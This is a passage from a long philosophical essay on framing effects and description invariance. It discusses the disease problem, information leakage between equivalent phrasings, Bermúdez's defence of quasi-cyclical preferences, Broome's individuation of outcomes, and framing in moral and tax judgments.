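|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem: "200 saved" or "400 die", with complete gambles | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both parts of both options: "200 saved and 400 not saved" or "200 do not die and 400 die" | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |
| "200 saved" against "2/3 chance that none are saved", or "400 die" against "1/3 chance that none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 points |

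The effect with complete descriptions was statistically significant and appeared whether the sure option or the gamble came first. The "at least" account predicts no effect here, because the descriptions leave nothing for the reader to fill in. It also predicts no effect when both wordings mention only the good parts or only the bad parts, since any ambiguity is then the same in both wordings. DeKay made nine such matched comparisons, including the complete one, and found an effect in seven.

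Most earlier studies found no effect with complete descriptions, but they typically tested those descriptions on fewer than 100 people. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024), which first reported the effect, also had only 97 people in that comparison. DeKay's repeat had 477.

So more than half of the standard effect disappears when the descriptions are complete, but some remains. The 71-point gap shows how much an experimenter can influence choices by selecting what to leave out, but it isn't good evidence of a violation, because readers of the two versions saw different parts of the outcomes. The 10-point gap is much better evidence. DeKay could account for it with a model in which a negated phrase such as "400 people will not be saved" counts as less bad than "400 people will die". If the model is right, these readers understood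 the numbers, but the wording still affected them.

People who read "200" as a minimum may be misreading it. Fisher (2020) distinguishes how people represent an option from how they evaluate it. Someone who misreads the number but chooses well on that reading has still made a mistake of comprehension. Linguists disagree about whether "at least 200" is the basic meaning of "200" or one that readers supply from context. In the original problem, participants were told to assume that the figures were exact scientific estimates, which favours an exact reading. But only the gamble's description covers everyone, which might suggest that the sure option's outcome is less certain.

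Context can greatly change how people interpret the numbers. When Mandel explained that only 200 doses of a vaccine were available, 71 per cent of readers took "200 saved" to mean at most 200, and 64 per cent took "400 die" to mean at least 400. On those readings the sure option is equally unattractive under both wordings, and an earlier experiment with a similar explanation had found no framing effect. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that reading a stated number as a minimum is less plausible for gambles over money, where people also respond to gain and loss wording.

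### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A listener can learn something from the wording of a description even when its numbers are exact and complete. McKenzie and Nelson showed this in 2003 with a four-ounce measuring cup that held two ounces of water. Speakers were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had previously been full than if it had previously been empty. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, describe the same pattern for a 500 ml glass. People tend to call the glass "half full" when the water has risen from 0 to 250 ml and "half empty" when it has fallen from 500 to 250 ml.

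The speaker's reference point here is the earlier level of the water in the glass, which is a fact about the situation, unlike the reference point in Kahneman and Tversky's theory. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) introduced the term "information equivalence" for pairs of descriptions that reveal the same things about the situation. They also found that listeners can work out the earlier level from how somebody describes the glass now.

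A speaker's attitude can leak in the same way. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe a research team's record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention the number of successful projects if the team was otherwise impressive than if it was otherwise poor. This gives managers a reason to favor a team described by its successes. People playing research supervisors did so in another experiment, giving a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed.

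Sher and McKenzie argue that a listener can draw different conclusions from logically equivalent statements, because the listener also learns which one the speaker chose. They accept that whatever follows from one statement follows from the other. But the fact that a speaker said "half full" is not logically equivalent to the fact that the speaker said "half empty".

A small calculation shows how the wording can change what a person should choose. A patient knows that a new treatment has an 85 per cent survival rate over five years. The usual treatment has a rate of either 80 or 90 per cent, and the patient thinks these equally likely. If the new treatment is better than the usual one, the doctor will say "85% survive" with probability 0.8 and "15% die" with probability 0.2. If it is worse, the doctor will say "85% survive" with probability 0.4 and "15% die" with probability 0.6. By Bayes'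 rule:

P(new treatment is better, given "85% survive") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

P(new treatment is better, given "15% die") = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/4

After hearing "85% survive", the patient should expect a survival rate of about 83.3 per cent with the usual treatment (2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 90) and take the new one. After hearing "15% die", the patient should expect a survival rate of 87.5 per cent with the usual treatment (1/4 × 80 + 3/4 × 90) and stay with it. The doctor says "85% survive" 60 per cent of the time, so a patient who follows this rule has an average survival chance of 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 87.5 = 86 per cent. A patient who ignores the wording has an 85 per cent chance with either treatment.

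The figures are invented, but the direction of the inference doesn't depend on them. If a speaker is more likely to use one of two phrases when some condition holds, a listener who hears that phrase should think the condition more probable than a listener who hears the other. The difference disappears if the patient already knows how well the usual treatment works, or knows that the doctor tossed a coin to choose the phrase.

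Most framing experiments assign the wording at random, so the wording carries no information about the treatment. But participants who don't know this may reasonably treat the text as they would a doctor's remark. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate how fatty or lean some ground beef was, compared with other beef on the market, after reading "85% lean" and again after reading "15% fat". People rated it leaner under the first description, and 45 per cent gave two different ratings. When they saw the descriptions side by side and could revise their answers, only 15 per cent did. On an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, those who had given different ratings scored the reasonableness of doing so at 6.4 on average, and the others at 3.3.

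This supports the idea that some listeners take the wording as evidence about the market. It is less clear that they were right to keep different ratings once they knew that both phrases described the same beef. A shopper who has both labels has all the information from either and needs only one estimate. The different ratings make sense only if the listeners were judging what they would conclude from each label on its own.

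Information leakage also explains the disease problem less well than it explains beef and medical treatments. In the disease problem, the gain or loss wording applies to both the sure option and the gamble, so leakage could justify the usual pattern only if a speaker's decision to talk about lives saved were evidence for the sure option in particular. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has established this. Sher and McKenzie also point out in their encyclopedia entry *Framing effects* that a researcher can usually check logical equivalence by inspecting two sentences, but has to study how speakers actually talk to find out whether the sentences are information equivalent.

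### Fisher's exceptions

Fisher builds these points into the principle itself in *Description invariance* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2023). The plain version doesn't suit people, who often don't know that two descriptions refer to the same thing. A student who rates Cicero above Tully without knowing they are the same man is ignorant but not incoherent. An obvious repair would be to excuse anyone who doesn't know that the descriptions match.

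Fisher argues that this excuses too much. A customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. If the shop assistant then asks about "the Givenchy one" and the customer rates its fit higher than she would have rated the fit of "the yellow one", her ignorance doesn't justify the difference, because she has already felt how the dress fits and the brand is no further evidence of that. So a chooser may evaluate two descriptions differently only if she thinks they might refer to different things and the difference between those things would justify it.

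Fisher's next change makes the test depend on how the chooser understands the descriptions when making the choice. This conflicts with Tversky and Kahneman's appeal to reflection. In 2000, Kahneman wrote that the decision maker should consider both versions of a problem and then judge whether they differ enough to justify different choices. Fisher replies that comparing two versions is a different task from evaluating one and may change how people read the numbers. People might read "200" as a minimum when they see one version and as exact when they see both, without being able to report the change.

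Reflection also produces less agreement than Kahneman and Tversky suggested. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments by Deborah Frisch, published in 1993, with people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. In one experiment, 69 per cent of them said afterwards that the versions should be treated the same, and in the other only 47 per cent did.

Fisher's last change to the principle concerns what counts as the object being described. A basketball player who makes 40 per cent of his shots misses 60 per cent. Speakers tend to say "made 40%" when that is good compared with other players, and listeners infer this. If a performance includes how it compares with others, "made 40%" and "missed 60%" may describe different performances as far as the listener knows. If a performance is only the proportion of shots made, the phrases describe the same performance but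 suggest different contexts. A listener who rated the player higher after "made 40%" would then violate a strict reading of the principle. Fisher doesn't choose between these views. She adds another exception, for choosers who don't know whether the context is the same and would be justified in caring about the difference, so the listener doesn't violate the principle on either view.

Given these exceptions, she concludes that many apparent framing effects may not violate description invariance. Her claim is mainly that experiments have not ruled this out. This defence could become too easy, because an interpretation that people can't report could excuse almost any answer. The dress example limits the defence, because the supposed difference has to be one that would justify the evaluation. DeKay's result limits it further for the disease problem, because a defender now has to find a relevant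 difference between two complete descriptions with the same numbers.

### A test for a genuine violation

These arguments suggest a common standard for experiments on people and on machines. A changed answer violates description invariance if the chooser has the same relevant beliefs about the options under both wordings but evaluates them differently. To show this, an experimenter has to hold several things fixed:

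- Both wordings give the total and account for all of it under every option. In the disease problem, they also make clear that anyone who isn't saved dies.
- Both wordings mark the numbers as exact.
- Both wordings mention the same parts of each outcome, in the same order. Otherwise an omission can create an implicature, which is something a sentence suggests without stating it.
- The chooser knows the background facts that a speaker's choice of words might reveal, such as how well the usual treatment works, or knows that chance decided the wording.
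- One option is clearly better by the chooser's own standards, since a chooser who is indifferent or has no settled preference can take either.

The experimenter can check the chooser's beliefs by asking how many people will survive under each option or how the treatment compares with the usual one. If the answers differ between wordings, the wording has changed what the chooser believes. The chooser may have drawn a sensible inference or misread the text, but neither violates description invariance. If the beliefs match but the evaluations differ, the chooser has violated it.

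DeKay's complete descriptions meet the conditions about totals and omissions. But his sure options and gambles had equal expected values, so a participant who cared only about the average outcome could have chosen either.

An experimenter can ask one fresh copy of a language model about its beliefs and another to make the choice, so that neither answer influences the other. But the wording can still influence both answers. Models learn from text in which people's choice of words often depends on the facts, so a model could have learned to treat "15% die" as a sign that a treatment is worse than usual. If the prompt leaves out the usual survival rate, the experimenter can't distinguish that inference from a failure of invariance.

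## Whether it can be rational to value one outcome differently under two descriptions

Fisher's exceptions to description invariance excuse choosers who lack some relevant knowledge. They don't cover a person who knows everything relevant and still values one outcome differently under two descriptions. José Luis Bermúdez thinks such a person can be fully rational. He argued for this in the book *Frame It Again* (2020) and in a 2022 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which drew 27 commentaries. He answered the commentators in *Frames and rationality* (2022) and defended the view against a later critic in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation* (2026).

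### Agamemnon's preferences

Bermúdez's best-known example comes from Aeschylus. The Greek fleet is waiting to sail for Troy but has no wind, and a prophet announces that the goddess Artemis wants the commander, Agamemnon, to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. He can kill her or abandon the expedition. Bermúdez attributes two preferences to him:

- He prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People.
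- He prefers Failing his Ships and People to Murdering his Daughter.

Following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act, and Agamemnon knows it.

Write o for an outcome, a for an alternative to it, and F₁(o) and F₂(o) for the outcome under two frames, which are ways of describing or seeing it. An agent has quasi-cyclical preferences if three things are true at the same time:

1. The agent prefers F₁(o) to a.
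2. The agent prefers a to F₂(o).
3. The agent knows that F₁(o) and F₂(o) are one outcome.

An agent with cyclical preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whatever it picks, it prefers something else. Agamemnon prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People, and Failing his Ships and People to Murdering his Daughter, but he does not prefer Murdering his Daughter to Following Artemis's Will. His preferences would be cyclical only if we could replace "murdering his daughter" with "following Artemis's will" because they are the same act. He would then prefer the killing to the alternative and the alternative to the killing. That replacement requires description invariance, which Bermúdez rejects. Quasi-cyclical preferences therefore satisfy transitivity. In the notation used earlier, v(F₁(o)) > v(a) > v(F₂(o)), which is what Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency,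 except that the agent is aware of it.

Bermúdez argues that this can be rational because of how people form preferences. Decision theorists usually take an agent's values as given and ask only whether the agent pursues them consistently. But Bermúdez says people value things partly according to what they resemble and the emotions they stir, both of which depend on the frame. Someone who thinks of genetically modified crops as a kind of selective breeding may value them as they value traditional farming, but turn against them when thinking of farmers whose contracts oblige them to buy new seed from a large company every year. Each frame draws attention to one aspect of the crops and the reasons associated with it.

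In simple decisions this makes no practical difference. Bermúdez's claim concerns decisions in which several values conflict and the agent can neither ignore all the frames but one nor find a larger frame that includes the others. To do justice to such a decision, a person should look at it through each frame and respond to the reasons found there. The person may then have opposed preferences about one outcome, and Bermúdez holds that these preferences are rational because the process that led to them is rational. He requires that the frames not contradict each other and that none rest on false beliefs.

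### Orwell and the man holding up his trousers

Frederic Schick had defended a related view in *Understanding Action* (1991). Philosophers usually explain an action by what the person believed and wanted. Schick adds how the person sees the option when they act, which he calls their understanding of it. His example comes from George Orwell, who recalled going out to snipe at the fascist trenches during the Spanish Civil War. A soldier jumped up and ran along the parapet, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell did not fire. He explained that he had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

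On Schick's account, Orwell still believed that the man was an enemy soldier and still wanted his own side to win. But he now saw the shot as shooting a fellow creature rather than a fascist, and he valued it differently under that understanding.

The story gives Bermúdez less support than it might seem to. Orwell held his two views one after the other, while an agent with quasi-cyclical preferences holds both at once. His view also changed because he saw something new, not because he redescribed facts he already had. The trousers showed that the man was no threat just then, and many people would count that as a reason to hold fire however the shot was described. Orwell also admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench.

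### Reasons, rules of thumb and trade-offs

Several of the commentators accept that Agamemnon is torn but deny that he has two opposed preferences. According to Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, both sides agree that reasons, emotions and desires can vary with the frame. Macbeth, for example, can wish to be king and also wish not to murder the king. The philosopher Francesco Guala holds that a person forms a preference from such wishes and has no preference until they have settled the conflict.

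Bermúdez replies that weighing all the reasons neutrally can't always settle the matter, because the force of some reasons depends on the frame in which they appear, and neutral weighing would weaken them. In such cases, he says, a rational agent can have "more than one maximally all-things-considered preference ordering". As Dohrn points out, this is hard to make sense of if "all things considered" has its usual meaning, since each ordering leaves out the force of whatever appears only in the other frame. Dohrn suggests Bermúdez may mean that the agent somehow takes account of every reason, although only some are vivid at a time.

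Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, reads the two statements about Agamemnon as general preferences that hold other things being equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can still take tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. Similarly, Agamemnon can prefer, as a rule, failing his people to murdering his daughter, but still judge that in this case he should kill her. Both general statements are true of him, but he has a single preference about this particular killing, however it is described, so he does not violate the extensionality principle.

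Bermúdez gives Lau and Guala the same answer, that a preference is a psychological state and a person's overt choices don't settle what it is. In 2026 he develops the point with Macbeth, who kills King Duncan although he owes him a double duty as kinsman and host. On Bermúdez's reading, Macbeth preferred bravely taking the throne to backing away from his resolution. The act alone might suggest that he preferred murdering the king to fulfilling his duty, but Bermúdez thinks this gets Macbeth's state of mind completely wrong. He finds the evidence in what Macbeth says, because "verbal behavior is behavior too".

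This is convincing about Macbeth's motive but less so about his preferences. A man who has a tooth pulled to end the pain doesn't want the pulling for its own sake, but he still prefers the pulling and the relief together to keeping the tooth. Lau can say the same of Macbeth, who wanted the throne and accepted the murder as part of it.

In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that compared with abandoning the expedition, killing Iphigenia is worth +10 to Agamemnon as commander and −8 as a father. If he weights the two aspects equally, the killing totals 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1. If the word "murder" shifts his weights to 0.3 and 0.7, it totals 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6, and he refuses. The frame reversed his choice by changing the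 weights in an ordinary trade-off, but he never preferred each course to the other at the same time. Weisel and Zultan allow that a frame can also change how a person perceives an aspect, in cases where its effect doesn't break down into separate parts.

The calculation also shows why calling something a trade-off doesn't make it rational. If only the word changed the weights, Agamemnon has violated description invariance in the usual way. Bermúdez included Weisel and Zultan in his reply about preferences as psychological states. He can also answer them with his account of hard decisions, which covers only values that the agent can't measure on a single scale. If he is right about that, Agamemnon has no correct weights to use.

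### Having both preferences or neither

If the values have no common measure, though, Agamemnon may have no preference between his two courses. Two of the 2022 commentaries, *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* and *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, raise this possibility. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, for example, must either stay with his mother or leave to fight the Nazis. Staying ranks first by his duties as a son, but leaving ranks first by his duties as a citizen. Suppose he prefers one course to another overall only when both rankings place it higher. He then prefers staying with his mother to deserting her for no purpose, but has no preference between staying and fighting.

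Bermúdez's reply to Guala shows where he would disagree with this reading. He gives the student two complete rankings, each taking account of everything it can, while a defender of incomplete preferences gives the student one ranking with a gap in it. The two accounts are hard to tell apart by observation, because both predict hesitation, regret whichever option the student chooses, and a choice that may depend on how the question is put. But a gap in a ranking, unlike a pair of opposed rankings, is compatible with description invariance, so these stories give no reason to abandon the principle. Showing that an agent has both preferences rather than neither requires behaviour that a gap can't explain.

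Bermúdez has suggested that regret is a sign that the opposed preference survives the action, as when Macbeth feels remorse after killing Duncan. Dohrn answers that Macbeth may have changed his preference afterwards, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests, or may still have the conflicting wishes that Guala describes. Regret is equally consistent with an incomplete ranking, because a person who takes one of two incomparable goods can regret losing the other.

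### Whether Agamemnon already has a neutral view

Bermúdez also needs the premise that preferences attach to outcomes under frames. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that Bermúdez's own examples undermine this premise. Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same outcome. To know this, he must be able to think about the outcome in a way that is neutral between the two frames. Fisher argues that once he can do so, he is rationally committed to forming an overall preference about it.

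In the 2022 article, Bermúdez wrote that nobody ever chooses from a "purely extensional opportunity set", a set of options considered apart from any description. He now concedes that on one reading this was stronger than he needed. Following the philosopher Gottlob Frege, he holds that people can want or prefer a thing only as it appears to them in some way, but that most of the time they choose as though this made no difference. When they discover that two descriptions fit the same option, they usually revise their preferences at once. Bermúdez claims only that in some hard cases a person makes this discovery and doesn't revise.

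Description invariance requires Agamemnon only to recognise that the reasons he sees under the two frames all concern one act, and he already recognises this. Fisher doesn't need to claim that he can escape descriptions altogether. In a sense he can't, since "killing Iphigenia" is a description too. Dohrn makes a similar point about how preferences form. If some reasons do move people only through a frame, it follows that frames influence which preferences people end up with, but not that those preferences are about framed outcomes. Similarly, a preference someone forms while drunk isn't a preference about drunken outcomes.

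### Acting on opposed preferences

Most of Dohrn's criticism concerns the fact that Agamemnon has to act. Dohrn replaces him with Jean Valjean from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, whose problem is easier for a modern reader to share. Valjean, living in disguise, runs a business that supports a whole town. He learns that another man faces punishment for offences Valjean committed long ago. He can turn himself in, or stay hidden and go on helping the people who depend on him. He spends a night looking at the choice from one side and then from the other.

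Dohrn distinguishes whether the thinking behind a set of preferences is rational from whether it is rational to act on them. He grants for the sake of argument that Valjean's night of reframing is good thinking and might justify opposed preferences. But he argues that these preferences still can't guide Valjean, because whether Valjean turns himself in or stays hidden, he knows that there is something he prefers, under one frame, to what he is doing. Bermúdez himself counts cyclical preferences as irrational because they put an agent in this position.

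Bermúdez answers that Dohrn has left the frames out of his description of the options. On Bermúdez's account, Valjean turns himself in as a way of taking responsibility for his past, and he prefers no other option to that. He ranks turning himself in lower when it is seen merely as saving a ruffian, but that is a different object of choice. However, Valjean can't choose one of these objects without the other, which makes them poor candidates for separate options. He will leave the town in ruins whichever frame he has in mind at the police station, and he knows it.

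Bermúdez agrees with Pettigrew that there is a related problem in explaining how an agent gets from opposed preferences to an action. If Valjean settles on one frame and drops the other, he acts by giving up his quasi-cyclical preferences. If he acts on whichever frame happens to be prominent at the time, his choice seems accidental.

Bermúdez thinks that a frame can be prominent for good reasons, and his example is self-control. A person on a fitness programme is tempted to stay in bed. She prefers the immediate satisfaction of staying there to the longer-term gain in fitness. But she also prefers resisting temptation to immediate satisfaction, and she knows that resisting temptation and getting the longer-term gain are the same option. If she has trained herself, as part of a considered plan for her life, to see the choice as one about resisting temptation, she gets up because of that training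 and not by chance.

Experiments support part of this, since redescribing a reward can help a person wait for a better one. In 1975 Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker told children that they could have a small treat at once or a larger one if they waited. Children prompted to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds and pretzels as little brown logs waited 13 minutes on average. Those prompted to think of them as chewy or salty waited about 5. But the experiment can't show that the patient children still had their original preference for the small treat. Dohrn proposes that reframing replaces one preference with another, and he sees no advantage in keeping the first, which caused the trouble. His most damaging objection applies to any such technique. If the agent has a good way of telling which frame should guide her, she can use it to decide what she prefers, and she no longer needs the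 opposed preference.

### Putting the difference into the outcome

The self-control example has another weakness. Lau points out that if overcoming a temptation is valuable, it was valuable all along. The woman who saw only a gain in fitness left that value out when she judged what getting up was worth. Once she includes it, the total value of getting up is the same under both descriptions, and that total decides whether she should get up.

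The same thing happens in a game that Bermúdez uses to argue that frames can explain cooperation. You and I are in a car stuck in the snow, and each of us can dig or stay in the car. The first number in each cell is my payoff and the second is yours.

| | You stay | You dig |
|---|---|---|
| I stay | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| I dig | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

If I consider only my own payoff, I prefer staying in the car while you dig (4 for me) to digging together (2 for me). According to Bermúdez, if I think as a member of a team, I prefer digging together. This second ranking comes from fairness, which the table leaves out, and can't come from the total payoff, which is 5 when one person digs and only 4 when both do. Lau concludes that a person who switches frames had not fully assessed the fairness of the situation before. If exploiting your work is worth −3 to me, then staying in the car while you dig is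 worth 1, digging together is worth 2, and my ranking is the same under both frames.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome examined the general form of this way of removing an apparent inconsistency. His character Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. These preferences seem circular. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering, but not if he has turned down Rome. If these count as two different outcomes, he can rank all four from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

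The trouble is that anybody can do this with any preferences. For wording, the recipe is simple. In place of the option o(d) that a description picks out, count the option together with its description as the outcome:

o\*(d) = (o(d), d).

Two descriptions now pick out the same outcome only when they are the same description. Every chooser then satisfies the requirement that v(d) = v(d′) whenever o\*(d) = o\*(d′), because any description has the same value as itself. The agent that priced one train ticket at $60 and $40 satisfies it too, but still loses $16 in a single round with the trader. Since nobody can violate the requirement, it gives no guidance and can't explain what was wrong with that agent.

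Broome's remedy is to count outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If a person has reason to care about cowardice, Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different outcomes and his preferences are consistent. Otherwise they are the same outcome and his preferences are circular. The agent with the ticket has no defence, because there is no reason to care whether the ticket says "if either train is late" or "unless both trains are on time".

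A drawback of the rule is that one has to say which preferences are rational before checking whether they are consistent. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that a person's preferences can be irrational only if they clash with each other. Broome argues that these theorists can't use his rule, and that without it the demand for consistency excludes almost nothing. People also disagree about what is worth caring about, so the rule turns some disputes about consistency into disputes about reasons. That seems right, because whether Maurice is inconsistent does depend on whether cowardice matters, and formal analysis of his preferences can't settle the question.

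### What wording alone can justify

Broome's rule helps Maurice because his two ways of staying at home differ in which trip he has turned down. No such fact distinguishes following Artemis's will from murdering Iphigenia. Agamemnon does both in a single act, with the same circumstances and consequences, so only the frame differs. If that difference gave him a reason to prefer one to the other, they would count as two outcomes and he would satisfy description invariance. If it doesn't, he values one outcome in opposing ways without justification. Bermúdez can't choose the first option, because his claim is about an agent who knows that there is only one outcome.

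Lau lets frames be part of what a person chooses, but in a way that passes Broome's test. He cites evidence that students who regard intelligence as something they can develop tend to do better. A project may succeed only if the person takes it on with the right attitude, so the person chooses the project together with a commitment to that attitude. Descriptions can affect enjoyment too. In 1988 Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth reported that people rated the same ground beef more favourably when its label said "75% lean" than when it said "25% fat", although the effect shrank once they had tasted it. A diner who will enjoy the beef more under the first label has a reason to choose the beef with that label. In both examples the description changes what happens, so the chooser is comparing different outcomes.

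A description can also bring a neglected reason to mind. This is probably the most useful point in Bermúdez's account, and anyone facing a hard decision would benefit from describing it in several ways before choosing. But a person who benefits from this was not yet considering everything they knew. Once they consider all the reasons, they no longer have any grounds for valuing the outcome differently under the two descriptions.

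The remaining possibility is that the agent considers everything and finds neither option better, because the two are exactly tied or have no common measure. Such an agent may take either, and may choose by the wording as they might by a coin toss. A fully informed Agamemnon could then sail under one description and go home under another without any fault in his preferences. But he could equally do the same thing both times, since the wording would never give him a reason to choose differently.

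To show that a fully informed agent *should* choose differently under two descriptions, Bermúdez would need reasons that no agent, however capable, could consider together. He claims that some reasons lose their force outside their frame, and Dohrn asks whether this claim is about human psychology or about what the reasons require. The examples support at most the psychological claim, because their heroes seem able to consider both sides together. Valjean does so for a whole night. In Aeschylus's chorus, Agamemnon speaks of the doom that will follow if he disobeys and of a father's hands stained with his daughter's blood, and he asks in the same speech which is worse.

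## Moral judgments that change with the wording

Agamemnon knew that both descriptions fitted the same act. People judging a policy or someone else's conduct often don't know this, and can condemn under one description what they approve under another. The economist Thomas Schelling showed his students at Harvard's Kennedy School that they had done this with a tax rule. Daniel Kahneman retells the exercise in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), and Matt Zwolinski quotes his conclusion in *Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians.

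Schelling told his students that the tax code gave every family a standard exemption for each child, and asked whether the exemption should be larger for the rich than for the poor. Almost all of them said no. He then pointed out that the code could have treated a family with two children as the normal case and imposed a surcharge on families with fewer. When he asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, the students again said no.

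The two answers conflict, as some figures from McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Framing and Taxation*, make clear:

| Couple's income | Tax without children | Tax with two children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $33,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 |

If the childless couples are the starting point, the last column shows a bonus for having children, and it looks wrong that the richer couple gets three times as much. If the couples with children are the starting point, the same column shows a surcharge for having none. It then seems right that the richer couple pays more, and charging both couples $1,000 would look harsh on the poorer one. But the bonus and the surcharge are the same amount, so cutting the richer couple's bonus to $1,000 also cuts its surcharge to $1,000.

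A childless couple with income y pays tax N(y), and a couple with the same income and two children pays C(y). The bonus and the surcharge are both N(y) − C(y). The students wanted this quantity to be no larger for the rich than for the poor when it was described as a bonus, but larger for the rich when it was described as a surcharge. No tax schedule can satisfy both demands.

McCaffery and Baron showed such schedules to 49 people online. On average, they thought the bonuses gave too much to the rich and the surcharges took too much from the poor, although the final bills were the same. For one-earner couples with and without children, 19 people showed this reversal, one showed the opposite and 29 showed neither. Stefan Traub's earlier survey of 219 employees of German firms had not found the effect. Kuehnhanss and Heyndels (2018) found it among 608 political decision-makers, who gave larger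 premiums for children to poor families when the premium was a benefit, and to rich families when it worked through a tax.

Kahneman concludes that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". He thinks that here, as in the disease problem, people have no underlying preference for the wording to distort. That is plausible for the tax example. People who want to favour the poor know who should get the better side of a difference, but the starting point determines whether the difference is given or taken. The students may have had no opinion about the four tax bills before they saw the table. The claim is much less plausible for moral intuitions in general. If 29 of 49 people do not reverse their judgment even on an unfamiliar tax schedule, judgments they hold firmly may well survive rewording.

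### Whether harming and not aiding are losses and missed gains

Similar doubts arise about the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which matters to many moral theories. Philippa Foot described two rescues that Warren Quinn later used to defend the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In the first, a rescuer can save five people from drowning or one person drowning elsewhere, but not both. In the second, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. In each case, five people live and one dies if the rescuer goes to the five. Most people approve of saving the five in the first case and condemn it in the second.

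Tamara Horowitz argued in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998) that Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory can explain these reactions. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. Everyone in the first case is about to drown, so the reference point for the single person is death, and leaving that person is a missed gain. The person on the road is in no danger until the rescuer drives up, so their reference point is life, and their death is a loss. People could therefore condemn the second rescue without holding that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If the reference point can move with the wording, as it does in the disease problem, their reactions are poor evidence for a moral distinction between doing and allowing harm.

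In *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, Kamm (1998) rejects this reduction. On her view, the baseline that matters is what the person would have had without the agent. This is a fact about the case, and it doesn't depend on whether we describe the drowning person as "losing a life" or as "not being saved". Both victims were alive this morning, so both suffer a loss in the ordinary sense, but if the rescuer had stayed at home, the person on the road would have lived and the person in the water would still have drowned.

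Wording may also affect how people classify an act. *Doing, allowing, gains, and losses* proposes that a change of baseline leads people to see the same action as doing harm instead of allowing it, and that they take more risks to avoid causing deaths than to prevent them. This could explain why people reject a programme under which "400 people will die". If so, they are making a mistake, because the disease causes all the deaths under either programme. Someone who correctly distinguished harming from not aiding would treat both descriptions alike. Cushman and Young (2011) similarly propose that the difference between acts and omissions influences moral judgment through people's beliefs about what caused the harm and what the agent intended.

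Even if Horowitz is right about the psychology, people who judge the two rescues differently do not violate description invariance, because only one of the rescues has a person trapped on the road. Her argument is about how much these reactions support the principle. An experiment could help decide between her and Kamm by varying the wording while keeping the threat to each person fixed, and then varying the threat while keeping the wording as similar as possible. If Horowitz is right, verdicts should change with anything that moves the reference point, including the wording, whereas people tracking Kamm's baseline should respond only to the threat.

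Mark van Roojen replies in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999) that Horowitz overlooks people's ability to reflect on their first reaction, ask whether the feature that prompted it matters, and accept or reject it. This is a good reply if the reflection brings in other considerations, such as what people may demand of one another, but it is weaker if the person simply has the same reaction again.

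### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument against moral intuitions

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If moral intuitions are unreliable in the circumstances in which we form them, and we ought to know this, they are not justified unless we can infer them from something else.
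2. Where the framing of a case influences an intuition about it, that intuition is unreliable.
3. Framing influences people's moral intuitions in many situations.
4. We should be aware that it does.
5. So in those situations our moral intuitions are justified only if we can infer them from something else.

Premise 1 concerns what it takes to undermine a justification, and *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* disputes the argument's assumption about this. Demaree-Cotton accepts the premise but denies one consequence that Sinnott-Armstrong draws from it. If someone learns that framing effects are weak, they lose a reason to doubt that torture is wrong, but what they learned doesn't become their reason for believing that torture is wrong.

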